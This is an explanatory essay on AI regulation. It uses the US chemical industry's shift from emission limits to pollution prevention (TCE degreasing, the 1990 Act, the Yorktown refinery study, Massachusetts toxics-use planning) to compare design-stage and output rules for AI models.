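# Regulating how AI models are built: what the chemical industry's move from emission limits to pollution prevention suggests

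## What is the difference between limiting outputs and changing how something is made?

A government that wants an industry to do less harm can limit the industry's outputs or push firms to change what they use and how they work. US pollution law of the 1970s mostly limited what factories released. From the mid-1980s, lawmakers added measures aimed at the production process, reasoning that a firm doesn't need to capture a pollutant it never makes. Legislators face a comparable choice about artificial intelligence (AI). A rule can address what an AI model produces, such as a fake nude photograph of a real person, or the data and methods a developer uses to build the model. The chemical industry's experience can inform that choice only if its terms also apply to AI, and writers on regulation use several of them loosely.

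### A filter or a different cleaner

Factories that make metal parts have to remove the oil from them before painting or welding. Many have used trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent that damages the nervous system, liver and kidneys and that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes as a human carcinogen. In a common machine called a vapour degreaser, the solvent boils and its vapour cleans the parts, but some of the vapour escapes.

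An owner who wants less TCE in the air can duct the escaping vapour through a carbon adsorber, a bed of activated carbon to which the solvent sticks. This is an end-of-pipe control, meaning equipment or treatment that captures or destroys pollution after a process has created it. The factory still boils as much TCE as before, and some of the pollution moves from the air into the carbon. Owners have to dispose of spent carbon beds as hazardous waste, according to a note in EPA's *National Emission Standards for Halogenated Solvent Cleaning* (1994), the federal rule for degreasers.

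The owner can instead wash the parts with a water-based cleaner. Danfoss Chatleff, a Texas maker of refrigeration components, eliminated 9,900 pounds of hazardous waste a year this way, according to EPA's *Case Studies on Safer Alternatives for Solvent Degreasing Applications*. It also saved about $36,000 a year, mostly in operators' time. At a Lockheed Martin plant, nine water-based or partly water-based systems replaced 36 of 39 vapour degreasers, and yearly solvent use fell from 125 tons to under 2. EPA assembled these cases to encourage other firms, so they are good evidence that the switch can save money, but not of how often it does.

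Changing the cleaner is source reduction, which means changing inputs, equipment or process so that less pollution arises. Under the *Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*, a practice counts as source reduction if it reduces both the amount of a hazardous substance that enters waste or the environment, before any recycling or treatment, and the resulting hazard to health and the environment. Without the second condition, a firm could qualify by replacing a solvent with a smaller amount of something far more poisonous. The Act ranks source reduction first, then recycling, then treatment, with disposal as a last resort. EPA's *Pollution Prevention Law and Policies* adds that recycling, energy recovery and treatment are not "pollution prevention". A plant that sends its used TCE to a recycler has therefore managed its waste better, but has not prevented pollution in the Act's sense.

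Source reduction can mean changing a process or equipment as well as replacing a material. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) describes how the manufacturer Eaton set out to replace its chlorinated degreasing solvent, while Eastman Kodak, which could find no substitute for the solvent dichloromethane, changed its processes and equipment. Sometimes the best place to intervene is earlier in the process. In an EPA case study, the lighting company Lightolier replaced its TCE degreasers, but the study also notes that using water-soluble coolants instead of petroleum lubricants would keep the parts from getting oily in the first place.

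Chemical engineers use a related term, inherently safer design, for lowering accident risk by removing or reducing the hazard itself instead of adding barriers around it. A tank of TCE can rupture no matter how good the alarms and containment walls are, but a detergent spill is much less dangerous. Switching to detergent is therefore both source reduction and inherently safer design. A tight lid on the degreaser is only source reduction, because it cuts the everyday loss of vapour but leaves a tankful of TCE on site that an accident could release.

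### Where a rule attaches and what form it takes

A legislator who prefers detergent to carbon filters still has to decide how to write the law, which involves two questions that people often confuse. One is whether the rule should apply to an input (the solvent), the process (the degreaser and how staff run it), a product the firm sells, the emission, or how someone uses the product.

Rules also differ in form. A prescriptive standard says which method, material or technology a firm must or must not use. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan and report on it, without specifying the method or the result. The terms can be misleading. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that prescriptive standards are also called "design" standards, even when they require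 only a device on a chimney.

EPA's degreaser rule lets owners choose between two of these forms, a prescriptive list of equipment and a performance standard. The owner of a small batch vapour machine may install one of ten listed combinations of equipment, such as a cover plus a refrigeration coil that chills the air above the vapour. Alternatively, the owner may show that the machine, when idling, loses no more than 0.22 kilograms of solvent an hour per square metre of solvent surface. A ban on TCE would also be prescriptive, but it would apply to the input. The rule also gives owners a reason to change the input without requiring them to, because it covers only machines whose cleaning fluid contains more than 5 per cent of six named solvents, so a plant that switches to detergent is no longer covered.

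The phrase "command-and-control" causes most of the confusion. McGuire and colleagues apply it to laws that order firms to cut pollution and sometimes also specify the technology, so it covers both emission limits and mandatory equipment. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses it only for prescriptive rules and treats performance-based regulation as a separate method. Emission limits and equipment requirements are also hard to separate in practice. For example, EPA's *Halogenated Solvent Cleaning*, a summary of the degreaser rule, describes the emission standards as reflecting the "maximum achievable control technology".

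Command-and-control, in either usage, is compatible with prevention. A ban on TCE would be a direct legal command, and it would force source reduction. EPA also counts most of the techniques listed in the degreaser rule as pollution prevention, because they keep solvent in the machine so that less of it becomes waste. Carbon adsorbers are the exception identified in the rule's note. The alternative to prevention is end-of-pipe control, while the alternative to command-and-control is another type of policy instrument, such as an emissions fee or a voluntary programme.

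### Rules that make firms plan

Management-based regulation is the least familiar form. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains it by dividing a firm's operation into the stages of planning, acting and output. Prescriptive rules intervene when the firm acts, performance standards when the results appear, and management-based rules when the firm plans. The stage does not determine where along the flow of materials a rule applies, because a firm can make plans about its inputs, its machines or its emissions.

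The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace those chemicals through the plant, write a plan for using less, and report on their planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but firms do not have to carry it out, and the public cannot read it. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Parker Hannifin Corporation Nichols Aircraft Division* (1995) follows one plant under the Act. In 1990 the plant used about 28,000 pounds of the solvent CFC-113 and 12,000 pounds of methylene chloride. By 1994, after switching to water-based cleaning, it used neither. The planning duty may have helped, but the plant had other reasons to switch, since CFC-113 destroys ozone and an international phase-out was under way.

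Other planning rules also require firms to carry out their plans. The US process safety management standard of 1992, which followed the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, requires firms to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process, write operating procedures, make sure staff follow them, and audit their own compliance every three years. Coglianese and Lazer consider the most significant choice in designing a planning rule to be whether it requires only the plan or also its execution.

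Their argument for when to use each form starts from the premise that firms usually understand their own operations better than officials do, but have little motive to spend money looking for ways to serve the public. The best form of rule then depends on two things.

- The first is how cheaply officials can measure the harm. If they can do so cheaply, a performance standard works well, because each firm can look for its own least costly way to comply. Degreasing is a fair example. EPA's rule defines emissions as the solvent added to the machine minus the solvent removed as liquid or in solid waste, which an owner can work out from records.
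- The second is how alike the firms are. If they run similar operations and their technology changes slowly, officials can find one good method and require it.

The case for management-based regulation is strongest where the harm is hard to measure and firms differ widely. Requiring firms to search for risks can then reveal improvements they would not have paid to look for, some of which also save money. Coglianese and Lazer describe these benefits as potential, because a firm can write a costly plan and never act on it unless the regulator can tell good planning from bad. Coglianese and Nash are more sceptical in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They think such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

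### How developers make and serve a language model

To apply this distinction to AI rules, it helps to know how developers build AI models. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building one.

The developer first collects a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Staff and software then remove duplicates and may also remove material that the model should not learn from. Removing such material before the main training is called pretraining data filtering, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a way to build safeguards into a system from the start.

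Developers then pretrain the model, which is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The model makes a prediction, an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, that determines what the model can do. Developers don't program the model's abilities one by one, so if one turns out to be dangerous, they can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

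The developer then shapes the model's behaviour in post-training. It trains the model on chosen examples, then rewards answers that people prefer and penalises those they do not. Developers teach a model to refuse certain requests at this stage. Much of the work is fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

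A developer turns a model into a product by joining it to a chat window, search tools and often a filter that checks requests and answers and blocks forbidden ones. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is the system around it. Most users reach such a system over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's computers and the developer monitors its use and issues updates. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, with or without the developer's filter.

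### AI rules on the same map

An output rule governs what an AI system produces or what people use it for. A design-stage rule governs training data, training methods or computing power, or specifies properties a model must have before release. The table compares five sample AI rules, some real and some invented, with chemical rules.

| AI rule | Chemical counterpart | Where it attaches | Form | Kind of AI rule |
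|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on a listed class of material | No cleaning of parts with TCE | Input | Prescriptive | Design-stage |
| Developers must study the risks of a model they intend to train, write a plan and report on it | Massachusetts firms must plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals | Process | Management-based | Design-stage |
| A finished model must pass a safety test before release | A cleaning product must pass a toxicity test before sale | Product | Performance | Hard case |
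| Every deployed system must run an output filter | Every degreaser vent must have a carbon adsorber | Emission | Prescriptive | Output |
| No system may produce sexual images of real people without their consent | No idling degreaser may lose more than a set amount of solvent | Emission | Performance | Output |

The output filter doesn't change what the model can do, much as the adsorber leaves the TCE in the plant. The image ban would regulate use if a legislature aimed it at the person who makes or posts the picture, and the developer would then have no duty under it. Teaching a model to refuse is harder to classify. It changes the weights, so a rule requiring it would be a design-stage rule. But it comes after pretraining has given the model its abilities, and in that respect it resembles a treatment step inside the factory.

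A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It determines who has to comply, while the duties themselves can fall anywhere in the table. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way of setting a regulation's scope, and cites a vetoed California bill, SB 1047, whose criteria included a training cost of $100 million.

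Existing AI governance covers the early stages of a system's lifecycle, but with weaker requirements than it applies later. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts thirty-three governance provisions by stage. Of the eleven that apply during development, ten try to shape decisions without requiring evidence of what the developer did. All twenty-two that apply later require evidence, such as documentation. These counts depend on how each provision is classified, but the difference is large enough that some reclassification would not eliminate it.

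A required test of a finished model is harder to classify, but under Coglianese and Lazer's distinction it is a performance standard. They classify a rule that a car or consumer product must pass a safety test as a performance standard, and a rule that it must have certain features as a prescriptive one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes performance standards for AI and describes current standards as almost entirely about process. A public authority would set a numerical tolerance, comparable to the 10⁻⁹ standard in aviation, and a developer would have to show before deployment that the system met it.

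The test is harder to classify. It is a design-stage rule under the earlier definition, because it requires the model to have a certain property before release. But an examiner checks for that property by looking at outputs, and the test doesn't specify how to train the model. How a developer can pass depends on what the examiner tests. If it is the whole system, a developer whose model fails can add a stronger filter and try again, just as a degreaser's owner can meet an emission limit with an adsorber. A filter can't affect a test of the bare weights, so the developer would have to change the model. This second test is the relevant one for an open-weight model, because people who download the weights can leave the filter out.

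## Why did pollution law turn from emissions to the production process?

In 1970 the US Congress began setting national limits on what factories released. By 1990 it had declared that factories should, where feasible, avoid creating pollution in the first place. Congress changed its approach because pollution that firms captured in one place turned up in another, disposal became expensive and legally risky, and a chemical disaster in India led Congress to make factories publicly disclose what they released. The change was limited, since Congress kept the emission limits and the 1990 law did not require any firm to redesign anything.

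### Separate limits for air, water and land

The main statutes were the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972 and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which covers hazardous waste. Each dealt with one destination for pollution, such as air or water, and EPA administered them from separate offices. Firms mostly complied by adding treatment equipment.

This worked fairly well for the problems of the time. *Amoco/USEPA Pollution Prevention Project* (1991), a joint study of an oil refinery by Amoco and EPA, credits the rules of the 1970s with cutting releases from chimneys and pipes. Few firms or permit officials had experience with pollution control, but with a specified technical solution both knew what to do. It also put competitors under roughly the same burden. Schmitt and Harper looked back on the study in *EPA-Amoco Yorktown Project*, from about 1994. Harper,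 the EPA speaker, still called command and control "extremely effective" and thought its costs were small for most industries, except oil refining.

The weakness of treatment equipment was that the pollutants it caught still had to go somewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, reported in *Serious Reduction of Hazardous Waste* (1986) that air and water controls typically produced hazardous solid waste, which went to landfills and too often leaked into groundwater. For instance, power stations that scrubbed acid gases from their smoke produced large volumes of sludge.

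Each statute covered one destination, so officials could easily miss these transfers. For example, nearly 90 per cent of waste from the degreasing solvent TCE went into air and water, outside the hazardous waste law, and most toxic air emissions were not yet subject to any limit. An official who looked only at regulated hazardous waste would have seen about a tenth of the TCE waste. By contrast, 80 per cent of waste from cadmium, a toxic metal, went to land.

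### Disposal costs, liability and the 3M programme

By the mid-1980s the United States was spending about $70 billion a year on pollution control, and industry paid two-thirds of it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, over 99 per cent of federal and state environmental spending went to dealing with pollution that already existed.

Disposal had also become a legal risk. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the government could sue companies for the cost of cleaning up dump sites that had taken their waste. A firm that paid a contractor to bury its drums might face a much larger bill years later, and insurance costs were rising too. A firm could avoid this risk by not producing the waste. In 1984 Congress began to restrict the landfilling of untreated hazardous waste, and the same amendments declared that firms should reduce or eliminate such waste at the source wherever feasible.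 EPA had already named waste reduction its first choice for hazardous waste in 1976, according to *Waste reduction*, an article in the trade magazine *Hazmat World*. Judging by the spending figures, this preference alone seems to have changed little.

Some companies started earlier. The manufacturer 3M began a prevention programme in 1975. Joseph Ling, who made the case for it, argued that pollution controls "solve no problem; they only alter the problem". By 1986 the company counted almost 1,900 projects. It said they prevented almost 110,000 tons of air pollutants and over 13,000 tons of water pollutants a year, and had saved more than $292 million in total.

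These are 3M's own figures. The total savings include the cost of control equipment that 3M did not have to build, and sales of products that it might otherwise have had to withdraw as environmentally unacceptable. Part of the saving therefore existed only because the law limited emissions, since a firm that was free to pollute would not have needed the control equipment anyway.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave mostly practical reasons why more firms had not tried to save money through prevention. A firm can add treatment to the end of a process, but reducing waste takes detailed knowledge of the process and the cooperation of the people who run it. Managers worried that changing the process would spoil the product. Complying with the existing rules also took up staff and money that might have gone into prevention, so the rules that encouraged prevention also hindered it. Accounting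 could hide the benefit as well. Amoco and EPA found that companies often charged waste costs to a central environmental department, which gave the unit that made the waste little reason to reduce it.

The Office considered whether the government should require waste reduction. It concluded that setting and enforcing standards for so many different industrial processes would be "extraordinarily difficult", and that nobody could determine in advance how much reduction was possible, because this depended on each plant's circumstances. It instead favoured reporting, grants, a new office within EPA and perhaps a national goal of 10 per cent a year. Congress adopted much of this four years later, but not the numerical goal.

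### Bhopal and the public inventory

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Thousands of people died that night and thousands more later, according to EPA's *More on EPCRA*. The following August, a toxic chemical leaked from a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia. Workers and communities in several states were already demanding information about hazardous materials, and according to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory Program?*, the two accidents strengthened those demands.

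While Congress was renewing the Superfund law, Representatives Edgar and Sikorski proposed an amendment to make businesses report routine emissions that posed long-term health risks. This went much further than the House bill, which already required telling the public about some 400 extremely toxic chemicals. The House adopted the amendment in December 1985 by 212 votes to 211, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. The League of Conservation Voters' scorecard entry *Superfund* (1985) opens its case for the amendment with Bhopal.

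The connection was more political than technical. Knowing what a plant emits in a normal year does little to help its neighbours judge whether a tank might fail. The direct engineering response to Bhopal would have been inherently safer design, such as keeping less of the gas on site, but Congress did not require that. Given the one-vote margin, Congress could easily have passed a law about emergencies alone.

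The final law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of October 1986, created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturers that handled more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report their yearly releases to air, water and land, and EPA made the figures public. For 1987, the first year, more than 19,000 factories filed over 74,000 reports, according to EPA (2015). The inventory did not limit releases, so a plant could emit as much as before if it reported the amount and complied with its permits.

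Reporting was also far from complete. According to the editors' summary published with *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992), reported releases and transfers for 1989 totalled 5.7 billion pounds, but by its estimate more than 95 per cent of all chemical emissions went unreported.

### What the 1990 Act required

Massachusetts and other states began passing planning laws in 1989, and Congress passed the Pollution Prevention Act the next year. The Act's findings repeat the Office of Technology Assessment's conclusion that firms were missing opportunities to reduce pollution at the source because existing rules, and the work of complying with them, focused on treatment and disposal. The Act made it national policy to prefer prevention, then recycling, then treatment, but it qualified each step with "whenever feasible" and set no penalty for firms that ignored the policy.

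Most of the duties in the Act fall on EPA. The agency had to set up an office independent of its air, water and waste programmes, review its own regulations for their effect on source reduction, run an information clearinghouse and give matching grants to states. Congress authorised $16 million a year for three years to fund this work.

The only new duty for firms was to report more. A factory that already filed inventory reports now had to add how much of each chemical entered its waste before any recycling or treatment, how much it recycled or treated, and which source reduction practices it had used. A firm that had done no source reduction could say so and still comply. The figure for waste before treatment was an improvement, because a fall in releases can come from a better filter or a cleaner process, and only that figure shows which. EPA expected the extra reporting to cost industry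 $49.5 million in the first year, about three times what Congress had authorised for the programme.

The Act also left every other environmental law in force, according to the text on EPA's website. Congress extended emission controls the same year, through the Clean Air Act Amendments that led to the degreaser rule. Emission limits still applied a decade later. EHS Today's *BP To Spend $650 million on Pollution Control* (2001) reported a settlement over Clean Air Act violations at eight refineries of BP Amoco and a company it had acquired. BP Amoco agreed to install $650 million of pollution control equipment and pay a $10 million penalty.

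Grayson, an environmental lawyer, wrote that industry supported the idea of prevention but feared that EPA would use the new data on companies' processes to justify mandatory process changes, which industry "vehemently" opposed. The fear had some basis, because in 1988 EPA was still working out whether it needed a mandatory programme to minimise waste, according to *Hazardous Waste*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. In the end, EPA relied heavily on voluntary efforts, such as its 33/50 programme, which asked firms to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995.

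Prevention did not become the main approach in the rest of EPA's work either. In a self-assessment, EPA (2008) found that its staff considered effects on source reduction in nearly a quarter of rulemakings, or perhaps closer to half if two broad air pollution proposals were counted. By then, its strategic plans treated prevention as purely voluntary.

### The Yorktown refinery

The most detailed test of these ideas at a single plant took place between 1989 and 1992 at Amoco's oil refinery in Yorktown, Virginia. Amoco and EPA agreed to measure what the refinery released in normal operation, then look for the best ways to reduce those releases without assuming that existing rules had chosen the right methods. EPA did not promise immunity for any violations its staff found. The study cost $2.3 million, of which Amoco paid 70 per cent. Amoco stood to gain from a finding that regulation was wasteful,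 but a panel of outside experts reviewed the work. The study left out accidents, which require different skills and data to study.

Staff took about 1,000 samples over roughly a year. The refinery generated about 27,500 tons of pollutants a year. It recovered, treated or recycled about 12,000 tons on site and released the other 15,500, mostly to the air. Pollutants also moved around within the site. More than 370 tons of hydrocarbons a year evaporated from the wastewater system, and treating the water created over 2,000 tons of sludge. At a workshop in 1991, more than 120 people from government, industry, universities and public interest groups suggested over 50 ways to reduce releases. The team analysed 12 of them in detail and compared several packages, including the two below, using figures from Amoco and EPA.

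| | Controls under current and expected rules | Package chosen for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Types of source controlled | 8 | 6 |
| Airborne hydrocarbons cut, tons a year | 7,300 | 7,100 |
| Capital cost | $53.6 million | $13.2 million |
| Yearly cost | $17.5 million | $4.2 million |
| Average cost per ton | $2,400 | $590 |
| Cut in benzene exposure | 99% | 90% |

The chosen package would achieve 97 per cent of the required controls' reduction in hydrocarbons for about a quarter of the cost. But it would protect less against benzene, which causes cancer. It would leave 10 per cent of the original exposure, while the required controls would leave 1 per cent (last row). Removing most of that remainder may not be worth another $13 million a year.

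Most of the saving seems to have come from leaving out one project. The packages differ by about $40 million in capital cost, and the estimate for a new sewer and wastewater treatment system, which a 1990 benzene rule required, was $41 million. According to a March 1993 *Wall Street Journal* article that Schmitt and Harper attached to their talks, EPA had based the rule largely on a 1959 study, and benzene fumes from Yorktown's wastewater were a twentieth of what that study predicted. Much more benzene escaped at the docks, where workers pumped fuel into barges, and no rule yet covered the docks. EPA's air office objected late in the project that the test methods were improper and the conclusions too broad. Senior officials decided that the objections changed some findings but not the main ones.

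Source reduction cost an average of $650 a ton, compared with $3,200 for the other options. But carrying out every source reduction option in the study would have cut hydrocarbon emissions by only 16 per cent and benzene emissions by 25 per cent. The largest reduction in the chosen package came from a proposal to install flares at the blowdown stacks, which vent vapour from the process. Flares are an end-of-pipe control that burns off the vapour and produces other pollutants.

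Yorktown is therefore better evidence for letting a plant choose which sources to control than for source reduction. The name "Pollution Prevention Project" can mislead, because Amoco and EPA began the project before the 1990 Act and counted recycling, treatment and sound disposal as possible forms of pollution prevention.

Prevention usually did not pay for itself either. Better seals on gasoline tanks and a programme to find and repair leaks would have saved money, which Amoco had not known before the study. But Schmitt reported that the source reduction projects would, on average, break even only if each gallon saved were worth $2.50, and the refinery was selling gasoline for about 75 cents. The refinery already turned 99.7 per cent of its crude oil into products and fuel, so there was little left to recover.

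#### A source nobody had noticed

The blowdown stacks released about 5,200 tons of hydrocarbons a year, a third of everything that left the refinery. Amoco had thought them insignificant.

This is less careless than it sounds, because refinery emissions are hard to measure. Amoco and EPA point out that a degreaser's owner can estimate emissions from solvent purchases, but even a small refinery may have more than 10,000 valves, seals and vents that could leak. Yorktown's total hydrocarbon losses were about 0.3 per cent of the crude oil it processed, too little to show up when staff compared what came in with what went out. Emissions from one pond varied threefold within a few hours.

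The public inventory did not reveal the problem either. Yorktown's report covered only 9 per cent of the hydrocarbons it released, because most were not on the list of chemicals and EPA had exempted barge loading. Inspectors usually checked whether a plant had the required equipment, and seldom measured what came out of it. Amoco and EPA could both follow the rules and still not know where most of the pollution came from.

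Outputs can be hard to measure, although people who prefer to regulate them often assume they are the part a regulator can see. At Yorktown, measuring them took a year and about $1 million, and the team still sampled only selected sources.

#### Who would check the plan

The study proposed that EPA consider setting a reduction target for a whole site and letting the firm decide how to meet it. It also reported that EPA might not have the legal authority to do this, and that the agency lacked the technical and analytical skills to judge whether a site-wide plan satisfied the separate air, water and waste laws. Monitoring and enforcement would become harder as a result.

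The uniform rule was wasteful at Yorktown, but EPA could enforce it with the staff it had, because an inspector can see whether a refinery has installed a covered sewer. To confirm that Yorktown's own package had worked as well, EPA would have needed much of the information that the study took two years to collect. It would have needed the same kind of information for every other refinery, because the Yorktown figures would not apply elsewhere. Yorktown shipped over 80 per cent of its products by water, and it stood in an area that met federal ozone standards, so it had fewer hydrocarbon controls than many other refineries.

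The study changed little at Yorktown in the short term. In early 1992 Amoco asked for an exemption from the sewer requirement, and EPA refused because it had no procedure for waiving a rule, even when a study it had sponsored contradicted the rule's assumptions. Amoco built the system for $29 million, less than it had expected.

### How much each cause explains

Firms first turned to pollution prevention to save money. 3M started its programme in 1975, before Superfund and well before Bhopal, so neither liability nor publicity can explain the earliest efforts. But the savings depended partly on law, because much of the money a firm saved was what it would have spent treating pollution or disposing of it legally. At Yorktown, the value of the recovered fuel would not have covered the cost of most of the source reduction projects.

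Liability probably explains why Congress made prevention its policy for hazardous waste in 1984, six years before it did so for pollution in general. Superfund suits concerned waste that firms had sent to dumps, so firms got the clearest legal protection from preventing waste. None of these sources separates the effect of liability from that of disposal prices, which were rising at the same time.

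The usual evidence that publicity reduced pollution is the fall in reported releases. Senator Lautenberg, who had written the 1986 reporting law, cited an EPA figure of 45.6 per cent since 1988 when he introduced a bill to extend it (*The Right-to-Know More and Pollution Prevention Act of 1997*, Lautenberg, 1997). But firms supplied the data, often as estimates, which can be far off, as they were at Yorktown. Air rules were also tightening over the same period, and firms could reduce releases by treating more waste as well as by making less. Publicity very likely had some effect, but this figure cannot show how much.

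No federal law in this history required firms in general to redesign their processes, but emission limits and disposal rules did much to bring about the shift by making pollution expensive enough for firms to consider prevention. Firms could also come to depend on such rules before acting. Amoco ranked vapour controls at the barge docks as its most effective option and budgeted for them in its investment plan. By about 1994 it still had not built them, because EPA had yet to issue its rule for the docks and Amoco did not want to install equipment that might not comply.

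## What did the preventive laws require, and did they reduce harm?

The federal Pollution Prevention Act let firms ignore its preference for prevention, so the real tests of preventive law were other state and federal rules. Massachusetts and other states required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. New Jersey, and later EPA, required plants at risk of a serious accident to look for safer designs. Studies comparing states suggest that the planning laws and related state programmes reduced pollution, probably modestly. There is no good evidence on whether safer-design reviews reduce harm, partly because serious accidents are rare and partly because the federal requirement has apparently never taken effect at an existing plant.

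### The duties in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act applies to manufacturers and some other businesses that have at least ten full-time employees and use a listed chemical above a threshold amount. The list has over 1,700 substances. According to the state environmental agency's annual *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (MassDEP, 2026), 425 facilities reported using 130 of them in 2024.

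Every July, each facility reports how much of each chemical it used in the previous year and where the chemical went. Some leaves in the product and some becomes waste, part of which escapes on site or goes elsewhere for treatment. Inputs should roughly match outputs, which gives officials a check they would not have if firms reported only their emissions.

Every two years, the facility writes or updates its plan. It must identify ways to cut its use and waste of toxic chemicals and work out which would save money, but it doesn't have to carry out the plan. Certified planners approve the plans, and the agency audits several a year. The Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance and Technology's *Annual Report of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program* (2025) counts 101 active planners in mid-2023, of whom 46 could approve plans only at their own workplace, so some firms have an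 employee certify the firm's own plan. After one plan and two updates, a facility may use every other planning year to plan for something else, such as its water or electricity use.

Facilities also pay an annual fee based on how many listed chemicals they use and how many people they employ. The fees came to about $2.7 million in the 2023 fiscal year and paid for the programme, including its help for firms. A state office gives firms free, confidential technical advice, and the Toxics Use Reduction Institute trains planners and tests safer cleaning products in its laboratory. These services are fairly small. In fiscal 2023, the advisers worked closely with 17 facilities and the laboratory helped 13 businesses.

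Inspectors visited 60 facilities in the same year. The agency issued 35 notices of noncompliance and one penalty notice, for problems such as late or incomplete reports and failures to plan.

### What the Massachusetts figures leave open

The Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance and Technology reports that facilities under the Act cut their use of toxic chemicals by 62 per cent and their on-site releases by 76 per cent between 2007 and 2021, after adjustment for production. By 2024 the reductions had reached 71 and 84 per cent, according to MassDEP.

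The adjustment estimates how much a factory would have used or wasted if its output had stayed the same. In MassDEP's example, a factory makes 1,000 machine parts and 100 pounds of waste in one year, then 900 parts and 80 pounds in the next. Its waste has fallen by 20 per cent, but half of that is because it made fewer parts. Dividing 80 by 0.9 gives 89 pounds, so the adjusted reduction is 11 per cent. Across Massachusetts, the adjustment instead makes reductions look larger, because firms reported that production rose by 63 per cent between 2007 and 2024.

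| Toxic chemicals, 2007 to 2024 | Change in pounds | Change adjusted for production |
|---|---|---|
| Used | −53% | −71% |
| Became waste, before any treatment | −33% | −59% |
| Left in products | −16% | −49% |
| Released on site | −74% | −84% |
| Sent elsewhere for treatment, recycling or disposal | +6% | −35% |

The adjusted figures better show whether factories changed how they work. But the exposure of people who live near a factory depends on the total pounds of chemicals, regardless of how much the factory produces, so the unadjusted figures are more useful for judging harm.

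On-site releases fell much more than waste did on either measure, so some of the improvement came from treating waste or sending it elsewhere, which the federal Act does not count as prevention. Even so, a 59 per cent reduction in waste per unit of production would be a large effect if the Act caused it.

There is reason to doubt that the Act caused the entire fall in reported use. One plant, Styrolution, accounted for over a quarter of all reported use in 2007 and closed in 2014. Its 2007 use equals nearly half of the total fall in pounds since that year. The production adjustment does not seem to have corrected for the closure. Total use fell by 26 per cent between 2014 and 2015, while the production index fell by only 1 per cent.

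Reporting thresholds create a similar problem. Suppose a firm must report a chemical if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. If the firm only cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its reported use and releases of that chemical still fall to zero. In Massachusetts it may also escape the fee and the planning duty, so it has a reason to aim for just under the threshold. This is probably common. Of the 26 facilities that stopped reporting between 2023 and 2024, 13 had reduced their use below the thresholds and nine had closed.

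In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on an EPA-funded Harvard project, Stavins and Miller estimate that up to 40 per cent of the observed decline in Massachusetts releases may have come from plants dropping below the thresholds. This is an upper limit based on data about two decades old, so subtracting 40 per cent from the current figures would be a mistake.

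The biggest problem is that the state's figures have no comparison group. In states without planning laws, too, federal air rules tightened, cleaner equipment became available and some factories closed. To measure the effect of the Massachusetts Act, researchers have to estimate what the state's factories would have done without it.

### Comparisons between states

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. The total pounds of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under the laws, and those plants were more likely to report source reduction.

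Bennear's study is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do, even when they are free to ignore the plans they write. The source reduction result matters as much as the fall in releases, because a plant can cut releases with a filter alone. The study was not a randomised experiment, so states that passed planning laws may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected pollution. It also relied on figures that firms reported themselves, and it measured chemicals in pounds, so a plant that switched to a smaller amount of a more dangerous chemical would count as an improvement.

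In the Brandeis University working paper *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, Bui (2011) looked at a wider set of state programmes. These offered firms technical advice, training, grants and awards, or charged filing fees and penalised firms that did not report. Bui followed 7,157 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003 and compared their releases before and after their states adopted a programme.

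Average releases were about 40 per cent lower after adoption than before. Once Bui controlled for differences between plants and for changes that affected all plants in a given year, the programmes accounted for a fall of only about 12 per cent. The rest would probably have happened anyway. The same ratio cannot be applied to Massachusetts, but the gap shows how much a simple trend can overstate a law's effect.

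The 12 per cent is also an average of two very different results. Releases fell by about 23 per cent in states that adopted programmes before 1990, but the estimate for states that adopted them later was around 5 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bui suggests that firms in the later states had already learned from the earlier ones. If so, the comparison understates the programmes' effect, because plants in the comparison group benefited too. But the same pattern would appear if the programmes did little and the early states were improving for some other reason.

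The 23 per cent estimate gives a percentage change at a small plant the same weight as one at a large plant. Measured in pounds, average releases per plant in the early states fell by only 2 per cent after adoption. Bui attributes the small size of this drop to 15 plants in the chemical and metal industries. So the typical plant seems to have become cleaner while total pollution barely changed.

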